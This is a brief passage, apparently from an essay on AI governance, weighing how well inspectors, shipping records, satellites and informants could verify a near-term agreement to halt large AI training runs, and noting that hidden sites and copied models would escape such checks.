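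An agreement reached in the next few years would have to rely on inspectors, shipping records, satellites and informants. These should be enough to confirm that the largest known data centres have stopped. They could not rule out a slower training run at a hidden site, and would reveal almost nothing about who is running a model that has already been copied.
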